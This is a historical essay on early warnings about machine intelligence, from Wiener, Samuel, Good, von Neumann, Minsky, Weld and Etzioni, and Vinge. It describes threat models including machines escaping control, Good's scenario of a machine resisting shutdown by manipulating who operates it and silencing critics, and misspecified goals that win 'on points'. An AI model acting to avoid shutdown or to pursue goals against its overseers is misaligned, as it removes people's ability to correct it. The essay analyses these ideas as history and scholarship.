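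Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This escape was very limited. The makers could no longer predict the programs' moves, but they could switch the programs off at any time. The programs were also still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, and losing at checkers harmed nobody. Wiener asked what would happen if someone gave a machine like this a more important job.

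Wiener's example was nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch the weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, since the number required would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly for the experience to be useful. The programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

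Hong shows why this seemed urgent at the time. A president had two or three hours to recall bombers after sending them out, but only a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which could not be recalled. Hong also reports Wiener's argument that the machines would probably do anything to win, even if humanity did not survive, but he leaves out Wiener's condition that this would happen if the rules of the game were wrong. Under that condition, designers could try to get the rules right, although they could never check them against a real nuclear war.

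Wiener also compared machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be helpful but also completely obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could be both. He suggested that in ancient Rome a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent master. He concluded that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines operated at higher levels. The comparison is the weakest part of the article, because Wiener gives no reason why a machine would have wishes of its own, as the Greek slave did before anyone bought him. Wiener also expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking for a long time, even if that level kept rising.

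Wiener also argued that being able to stop a machine, which people usually assume makes them safe, protects them only if they know when to stop it. He compared this with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but the brain receives no information about their position, so the patient falls over just as a paralysed person would. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch could fail to use it because nothing had shown him that anything was wrong.

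Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he discovers that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery does exactly what the owner asked, and he could have turned it off on any day of those six months. The designer could prevent this with a rule to stop when the warehouse is full, but only by foreseeing this particular problem. Wiener was concerned with consequences that nobody had thought of while planning the strategy.

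Wiener then turned to old stories, which he said show magic as literal-minded. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, killed by machinery at work. This story fits Wiener's point because the wish comes true exactly as worded. The *Arabian Nights* story of a genie who has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him does not fit, because the genie is hostile rather than literal-minded. Wiener also used the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The boy can see that something is wrong but doesn't know the spell to stop the broom, whereas the problem in the bottle factory example is a lack of information.

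Wiener concluded from these cases that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Stuart Russell took up this condition decades later. It leaves people two ways to be safe: they can keep the machine slow and open enough to correct, or they can get its purpose right the first time. Wiener did not say how to get the purpose right, and the war game suggests that it could be very hard.

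The article ends with science, which develops so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process. Scientists therefore have trouble judging whether their work serves the ends they care about, and Wiener warned them against assuming that it is always better to use new powers as quickly as possible. People are the fast part of the system in this example, but he thought any two controllers working at very different speeds would have trouble, whichever was faster.

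### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

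Samuel was right that a program follows rules someone wrote. But Wiener had already allowed that people could eventually trace a machine's behaviour back to its causes. He denied only that they could always do it in time. Samuel, for example, gave his own program the rules of checkers, a list of factors and a method for adjusting their weights. The weights it used to beat him came from hours of play. They followed from his instructions, as he said, but he did not know in advance what they would be.

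The idea of subsidiary intentions helps Wiener's case. In the war game, the programmers define victory as winning on points, and the machine uses that definition to derive a policy that ruins the country. Every intention comes from the programmers, as Samuel described, but none of them wanted the result. The same is true of the bottle factory. Samuel's account explains how such failures could happen and gives no reason to think they won't. It also doesn't address speed, or an operator who has a switch but doesn't know he needs to use it.

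Samuel had a good answer to the comparison with slaves. If a machine has no will of its own, the clever slave who manages his master is a poor guide to how it will behave, and Wiener himself had said in 1952 that machines had no independent will. Samuel was also right to object to the genie who wants to kill the fisherman. His final argument, that one must believe either in magic or that the human will is mechanical, probably would not have troubled Wiener, since cybernetics already explained deliberate human action and the behaviour of machines in the same terms.

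The disagreement reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated that the technology was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers and had an interest in reassuring people, but that is no reason to think he was insincere. He still held this opinion in 1981, when he was writing from Stanford.

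### Wiener's last book

In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener again cited Samuel's checkers program, although he now wrote more carefully that it learns "or at least appears to learn". He asked whether a creator can play a real game against something he has made. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created. The contest is real only if God can lose, and he cannot lose if he is all-powerful. Wiener regarded the inventor of a game-playing machine as a limited creator, one who could lose. The comparison is vivid but adds little to his 1960 argument, since checkers programs had already shown that an inventor could lose to his own machine.

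The book is clearer about how much Wiener expected of people. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he wrote that the future would be a demanding struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on everyone. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and that the essence of the danger was "intellectual laziness".

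Samuel, by contrast, described the later Wiener in his 1981 comments as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and in one draft he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. But Wiener had been writing about human failings all along. In 1949 he wrote about people asking for the wrong thing, and in the interview he talked about their laziness.

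Samuel also thought that events had shown Wiener's fears to be "largely unjustified", because computers had done so much good. They had, but Wiener warned about machines that have a badly chosen purpose and act too fast for anyone to correct, not about computers in general. Most of the useful office and factory computers of 1981 were not machines of that kind, so their good record is little evidence of whether he was right.

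## What did I. J. Good's intelligence explosion add?

Turing and Wiener wrote as if people would keep designing the machines. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, asked what would happen once machines took over the design work too. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to this question a decade earlier in lectures about machines that build other machines.

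### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

In a 1948 lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, von Neumann said he thought that automata (machines that run by themselves) above a certain level of complication could build copies of themselves or even something more advanced. He agreed that simpler automata could probably build only things less complicated than themselves, as machine tools usually do. This limit seems to arise because the maker has to contain a plan of the product as well as the tools to build it. Under this limit, a line of machines building machines would get simpler with each generation until it died out.

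He avoided the difficulty by separating the instructions from the machinery that follows them. One part of his imaginary automaton builds whatever the instructions describe. Another part copies the instructions without interpreting them. A third part runs the other two in turn and puts the copied instructions into the finished product. If the instructions describe the whole automaton, the product is a complete duplicate that can also reproduce. If someone adds a description of an extra device, the automaton builds that too. An accidental change to the instructions can pass to later generations, like a mutation.

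In a 1949 lecture in Illinois, von Neumann said that above the critical size this process could "become explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser thought this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but von Neumann was talking about complexity, not intelligence, and claimed only that such growth was possible. In his 1948 design, an improvement has to come from a person or a lucky accident because the automaton never works out what would be better, whereas Good's machines do.

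Good may not have taken the idea from von Neumann. In 1962, when he described the history of his "explosion", he cited only his own work, beginning with a 1951 remark in a statistics journal.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, ending in utopia or extermination depending on how the machines handled the problem. Burden and colleagues credit the idea to his 1965 paper, but he had already published it twice by then.

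The second time, Good (1962) explained in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* how people might build a machine that could design machines. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, with only the last million years spent in human form, so he reasoned that most of the work lay in the earlier stages. After the lizard-level machine, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

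How long an ability took to evolve may be a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Good pointed out that computers could already play draughts, which a lizard cannot do, so machines were not going to acquire abilities in the same order as animals.

Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than ever before. This is a weaker claim than the one people now associate with him, because a single large jump in speed would satisfy it, even without further acceleration.

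He also considered several reasons the explosion might not happen. Machines might have a ceiling, so that they remained useful for retrieving information and translating languages but produced mostly uninspired work. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as some companies and countries are too large to run well. An editorial note at the end of the essay suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. That objection is still reasonable, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

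Good wondered whether a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes the machine's reason to refuse, but its makers would be giving more power to a machine they already suspected of being selfish.

Good did not think motives required feelings. He wrote that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, whether or not it feels pleasure or pain. This answers Samuel's objection that machines have no will better than Wiener's slave analogy does, because it requires only a machine that steers towards a target.

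Good was optimistic about the politics. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these machines, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. Four years later, Jones's *Colossus* presented a similar union of two computers as a catastrophe.

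### The argument of 1965

Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Most of its fifty or so pages discuss how the brain might store and recall meaning, and only about four discuss ultraintelligent machines and their value. Good expected the first such machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuits, with a great many working at once.

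His argument fits in one paragraph of the paper. Written out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines would design better ones again, and the improvements would add up to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
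5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument depends most on premise 4. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to design something better than itself. His definition compares the machine with individuals, "any man however clever", whereas large teams build computers, using tools and knowledge that thousands of other people have developed. A machine could outdo each engineer separately and still do less than all of them together. Even if it could improve on its own design, the next improvement might be smaller or take longer to find. In an extract that Gizmodo published from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), the film-maker James Barrat calls Good's paragraph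 a "simple and elegant proof". The paragraph is elegant, but it is not a proof because it gives no argument for premise 4.

Premise 1 is also more demanding than it looks, because it starts with a machine far beyond human ability. B. V. Bowden, a British writer on computers, had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when people could already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then it was fairly probable that "at double the cost" it could be ultraintelligent. A machine that only matched a person might well be a waste of money, but Bowden's objection doesn't apply to one that is far more capable. However, Good gave no evidence for his cost estimate, and nobody had built a machine as intelligent as a person.

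Good thought someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". Both predictions were wrong, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. They don't refute his argument, which concerns what happens after the machine exists.

### How fast would self-improvement be?

Some arithmetic shows what premise 4 requires. Suppose the first redesign takes 24 months and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If r is 0.5, the redesigns take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on. When r is below 1, the total time approaches 24/(1−r) months as the number of redesigns grows.

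| r | What happens to the time per redesign | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It halves each time | Approaches 48 months |
| 0.9 | It falls by a tenth each time | Approaches 240 months |
| 1 | It stays at 24 months | No limit: ten redesigns take 20 years |
| 1.1 | It grows by a tenth each time | No limit: ten redesigns take about 32 years |

A small difference in r therefore separates an explosion from ordinary progress. Good's paragraph doesn't show whether r would be above or below 1. A more intelligent designer works faster, which lowers r, but the easy improvements may run out, which would raise it.

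The sum also can't hold exactly in the real world. At r = 0.5 the twentieth redesign would take about two minutes, which is too little time to manufacture a chip or run a long experiment, so r has to rise at some point. Machines could still improve a great deal before that happened, so this limits the argument but doesn't refute it.

Even if redesigns come faster and faster, an intelligence explosion also requires that the gain from each one not shrink too quickly. If each redesign makes the machine 50 per cent more capable, ten redesigns make it about 58 times as capable. If instead the first redesign adds 50 per cent, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on, even an endless series of redesigns, all finished within 48 months, would never make the machine more than about 2.4 times as capable as the original.

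In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated Good's paragraph as a question about how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself, and still described it as an open problem. He had debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and the philosopher David Chalmers later set out Good's premises more carefully.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory (a mathematical account of how much information a piece of data contains), took a different approach and asked what would follow if people reached human-level AI and then simply made more of it. He estimated that it shouldn't take much more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates of the original, with a total computing capability close to that of the whole computer science community. Doing this in ten years would mean doubling the number of machines about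 every nine months. To convey the effect on society, he listed inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, fission, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

Solomonoff's calculation does not depend on premise 4, because the copies can all be exactly as intelligent as the first machine. It requires only cheap enough hardware, which makes it easier to believe than Good's argument. But ten thousand human researchers have different training and make different mistakes, while ten thousand copies of one machine might all overlook the same idea. The copies would also have to wait for the same experiments.

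AI developers now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so people can start to measure r instead of guessing it. But the measurements are easy to misread. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in a 24-month redesign, ten times as fast as people would. The redesign then takes about 6.7 months, including 4.8 months of human work. In the next generation, even an infinitely fast AI could save only the other 1.9 months, unless it took over some of the remaining human work. So AI writing most of a developer's code may mean a large speed-up in one generation, but it does not show that the next generation will speed up again. Comparing the time between successive generations would be more informative, as long as staff and computing power stayed about the same. The comparison would also have to account for the size of each improvement, since a company can always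 release new versions faster by changing less in each one.

### Could people keep the machine docile?

People often quote Good without his proviso that the machine be docile. The collection of his quotations at organism.earth stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", which makes his claim look unconditional. Vinge kept the proviso when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

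Burden and colleagues say that Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, hints at possible risks. It is milder than what he wrote in 1959, when he openly mentioned extermination. It is also circular, because people have reason to trust the machine's advice only if it is already docile, and by then they have solved most of the problem.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) took the difficulty more seriously. He argued that a machine could avoid being switched off by influencing who operated it. He imagined that it would first have its critics, the "neo-Luddites", ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians. The comparison works only up to a point, because voters can remove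 a politician whose motives they misjudged, but by Good's own argument they might be unable to remove the machine.

In the same paper, Good called for an association to study the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. Later writers on existential risk often reason in the same way. Most of the paper was about other things. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. Readers at the time took more notice of what he revealed about his secret wartime work with Turing.

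By 1982 Good was asking how to give a machine good motives. In *Ethical Machines* he imagined giving it many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with examples of discussions about ethics. The machine would then work out one or more consistent general theories, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations, so nobody would have to write a complete set of rules like Asimov's. But the machine would learn what people call ethical, which is not always what is ethical, and Good allowed that more than one theory might fit the examples. The machine could also understand such a theory without acting on it.

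Good noted that philosophers had failed to settle the underlying questions in 2,500 years, so he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. He said only that nobody could rule this approach out. It has the same circularity as his 1965 argument, since people would have to trust the machine's answers about ethics before they knew whether its motives were good.

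Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Julius Lukasiewicz repeated it more cautiously in 1974, writing that survival may depend on the machine, or the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. According to Barrat, Good quoted the sentence in a short third-person autobiographical statement in 1998, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He said people could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition, and compared people to lemmings.

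The paper confirms part of this account. It begins with that sentence, and its introduction includes the remark, repeated in the statement, that people will probably build the "deus ex machina" in their own image. The evidence for the change of mind is Barrat's quotation. Good had considered extermination possible since 1959, so it would be misleading to describe the change as a move from confidence to fear. His view of governments changed more clearly. In 1962 he had expected rival machines to make peace between the superpowers, but by 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

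## Why did few AI researchers act on the warnings before 2000?

The scientists who founded AI in the 1950s set out to build the kind of machine that worried Turing, Wiener and Good. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field and proposed that ten people work on it for two months. One of their seven topics was self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion four years later. The proposal doesn't mention danger, but this is only weak evidence that they were indifferent to it, because few people would discuss danger in a short plan for a summer workshop.

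By the 1970s, researchers had thought about machines taking over. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture rather than weaken it. The takeover question set no date, so respondents could call the risk substantial and still expect it to be generations away.

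In June 1972 Donald Michie and nine other men from AI and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss threats to humanity from machines as intelligent as people. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a 2023 history of the meeting, they put off any action until the technology was further along. The history argues that they were disingenuous in saying 1972 was "too early" to speculate, and that threats to their funding and their own political views lay behind this position. But they may have been sincere, since about three-quarters of the people in Michie's poll expected to wait more than twenty years for human-level machines.

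So it is not true that AI researchers had never considered the risk. Almost none of them worked on it.

### Judgement, succession and other fears

Some of the warnings came from people outside the field or sceptical of it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer, repeated Good's idea in 1974 but doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do. If he was right, researchers had little to study. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, a critic of AI, wrote in 1987 that if anyone could create artificial intelligence at all, superintelligence might follow swiftly and bring "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, drafted a reply that December, *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. He concentrated on Schwartz's views about method, and argued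 that programs lacked common-sense knowledge more than they lacked clever algorithms.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a different objection. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with similar programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers tasks that call for wisdom and compassion, even if computers could do them.

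A 1984 magazine column, *Good Data Going Bad*, describes a television debate in which Weizenbaum struggled for words while Michie kept interrupting and looked "immensely smug". The columnist summarised Weizenbaum's case more sympathetically, as a warning that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and that people were letting market forces determine which ones were adopted. This argument is close to the older worry about dependence. But Weizenbaum would have objected to a computer judge even if it did exactly what its designers wanted and anyone could switch it off, so solving loss of control would not have satisfied him.

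Moravec accepted almost everything that Weizenbaum wanted to prevent. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he argued for building them anyway as protection against other disasters. His argument was partly mathematical. He reasoned that larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

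To take an invented example, a culture that faced a 1 per cent chance of destruction every century would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries and zero chance of lasting forever. But if growth halved the danger each century, to 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, its chance of lasting forever would be about 98 per cent.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't justify hurrying. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation is very unlikely to arrive in any given century, so taking an extra century to make the machines safe would add little risk. The argument also depends on treating machines that replace people as a continuation of human culture. Moravec was content with that because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. For someone who wants human beings to survive, the plan could cause the extinction it is meant to prevent.

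### Minsky's three risks

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, published the most complete warning by a founder of the field as an afterword to a November 1984 edition of Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a short novel about people who meet in a simulated world. *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984) mostly discusses how minds understand themselves, and introduces the risks through a prediction about programming. Minsky expected people to stop writing detailed instructions and to express their intentions through gestures and examples. Large "intention-understanding" programs would then write the code, and nobody would need to know how it worked.

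Minsky thought it was always dangerous for people to give up responsibility for understanding how their wishes will be carried out. He warned that the more choice of methods they give a servant, human or machine, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may find out too late that the servant misread their goals. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener had in 1960.

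The second risk goes beyond Wiener's advice to make sure that a machine's purpose was the one people really desired. Minsky thought people deceive themselves when they say that they know what they want but can't quite express it, because this assumes a single self at the centre of the mind with clear and consistent wishes. If Minsky was right, there may be no purpose that people really desire, and a better way of communicating with the machine would not help. His plainest statement of this, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", comes from a web version of his epilogue marked "considerably revised". It is missing from the "Society of Mind" version (1984), so he may have added it later.

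Minsky's "ultimate risk" was that people would design goal-achieving programs that made themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would want such programs partly for power and partly to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might first ask to know what they wanted most. "The slightest accident of careless design" could then lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's.

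The last step of Minsky's argument needs more support than he gave it. He did not explain why a slight accident would be enough, and his four examples (Williamson's humanoids, Colossus, HAL from *2001* and a program in Vinge's novel) are all fictional. His point about unclear wishes is stronger because it depends on facts about people that anyone can check. But he did not propose any research.

### Asimov's law as a planning problem

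Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, proposed safeguards for autonomous agents in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms". They warned that society would reject such agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. They were worried about small disasters, such as a robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, or a program that deletes irreplaceable documents when ordered to free disk space.

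Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. An ordinary planner accepts any sequence that reaches the goal. They added a constraint called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(C) if every instance of the condition C that is true at the start is still true after each action. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations, but it must not cause new ones. One advantage is that these constraints can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

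In their main example, the goal is to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and C is the condition that every file either is on the disk or has a copy on tape.

1. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex.
2. It compares the effect of the deletion with C and finds that C would become false unless the file is already on tape, which it is not.
3. It checks whether the threat is harmless because the file was already gone at the start. The file exists, so this fails.
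4. It checks whether the deletion has the harmful effect only under some condition that it could prevent. It has no such condition.
5. It must therefore copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space.

If there is no other way, the agent refuses the order. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, for example by recompressing any files it had to open. A direct order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*. This ranking is strict, so the agent can't get stuck between two balanced rules as Asimov's Speedy did.

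The method works only if the planner knows everything relevant about the world, nothing else changes the world while it acts, and the result of each action is certain. Someone also has to list the harms in advance. If the only rule were the one about tape, the planner could free space by another harmful method that nobody had thought to forbid, which is the same problem as in Wiener's bottle factory example. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to define harm. They also made little progress on the part of Asimov's law about harm through inaction, because an agent that followed it might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

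The response was slow. Pynadath and Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) as an answer to the call seven years after it was made. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the same question about learning systems, with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. It suggested, among other things, penalising changes to the environment in general, so that nobody would have to mention the vase specifically. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) dropped the assumption that the agent knows everything relevant. For instance, a robot may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone minds.

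### Did the founders expect human-level AI soon?

People who worry about AI risk often find the silence of AI's founders alarming because the founders supposedly expected success within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) checked many of the original forecasts and found the claim partly true.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Machines will handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future" | He gave no date |
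| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years | He expected people to keep many jobs |
| Marvin Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | He was 33 and lived until 2016 |
| Claude Shannon | 1963 | Machines smarter than people are "a long way in the future" | He doubted that it would happen at all |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | He gave no exact date |
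| Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Minsky denied saying it |

The *Life* article deserves little trust. Its author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot could explore the moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

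Muehlhauser is perhaps too generous to Simon's 1960 forecast. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services. But people could have a comparative advantage even if machines were better at everything, because it depends on what each party does relatively best. Simon's view about jobs therefore doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

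A bigger problem for the claim that the founders were optimistic but careless is that few people made forecasts. Only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser analysed date from before 1971, and most early papers contain nothing about the pace of progress. Shannon, who also signed the Dartmouth proposal, was cautious. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic, and Pierce replied that talking about a future nobody could disprove was "good clean fun". The claim therefore fits Simon, the early Minsky and probably McCarthy, but not the whole field.

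Researchers' optimism about how soon AI would succeed also doesn't match their concern well. I. J. Good expected early success and warned about extermination. Minsky published his warning in 1984, when he was already quoting McCarthy's joke that building an intelligent machine might take "four to 400 years".

### Explaining the silence

The simplest explanation is that the danger seemed far off. When Shannon was asked what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over, he said that this bridge was far away, "if we ever have to cross it at all". Many researchers also came to think human-level AI was distant after about 1973, when they realised how hard it would be to build. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The field's best-known critics gave no cause for alarm either. The philosopher Hubert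 Dreyfus, for example, argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not produce real intelligence. But the belief that human-level AI was distant cannot explain the behaviour of researchers who expected it soon, or of those who told Michie that the risk was substantial.

Earlier disappointments had also made bold claims risky for AI researchers. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation had failed, and the government cancelled its funding. A critical report in 1973 led Britain to end support for AI at all but two universities. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of "crackpottery". In 1984, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems (programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area), he told a panel of colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". A researcher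 who talked about superintelligence would have inflated those expectations further. Researchers therefore had a motive to keep quiet, and the history of the Serbelloni meeting suggests that some acted on it. This motive does not explain why few acted on the warnings before 1966, when money was easier to get and Samuel told readers of *Science* that machines had no will.

Researchers who thought about ethics often focused on more immediate problems. Simon's 1960 forecast came from an analysis of future employment. An issue of the magazine Computers and People (1985) carried an article on the social responsibility of computer scientists and an assessment of the Strategic Computing Plan, the Pentagon's programme for military AI. People were already losing jobs to automation, and military AI was already funded. But one magazine issue is weak evidence, and concern about weapons could have led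 researchers to Wiener's argument, since his main example was nuclear war.

The connection with fiction probably mattered less than people assume. It may have made the subject embarrassing, and Minsky published his warning in the back of a novel, but serious magazines also covered the subject. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) examined the public's fears for *Fortune* by explaining what AI researchers were doing. Weld and Etzioni printed Asimov's three laws on the first page of their paper, and the field's main American conference still accepted it.

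The main reason was the lack of a research problem, which affected even people who took the danger seriously. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to leave certain machines unbuilt, and Moravec wanted them to carry on. Good asked for an association to discuss safeguards, but did not say what work its members would do. None of this gave a doctoral student anything to prove, build or measure. Weld and Etzioni found a problem to work on by narrowing the danger to a program deleting a file, which a planner of 1994 could represent. Few people followed them, so having a research problem was not enough. Weld and Etzioni also had no comparable way to represent a machine that understood its operators and resisted them. The field's professional association did not convene a panel on long-term risks until 2008.

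## How did the concern pass to futurists and then to organisations?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event a singularity, a point where old models of the future stop working.

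Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that each pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. The first three routes depended largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years claiming such advances were thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

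The predicted dates depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, where a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. Vinge wrote that this could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in about 15 years and the second in about 50. Vinge thought the singularity might never come if the larger gap was real, because chips would become too complex to design before they became powerful enough.

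He thought, though, that if it could happen, it would. Work would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He rejected confinement and didn't expect much from building rules like Asimov's into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

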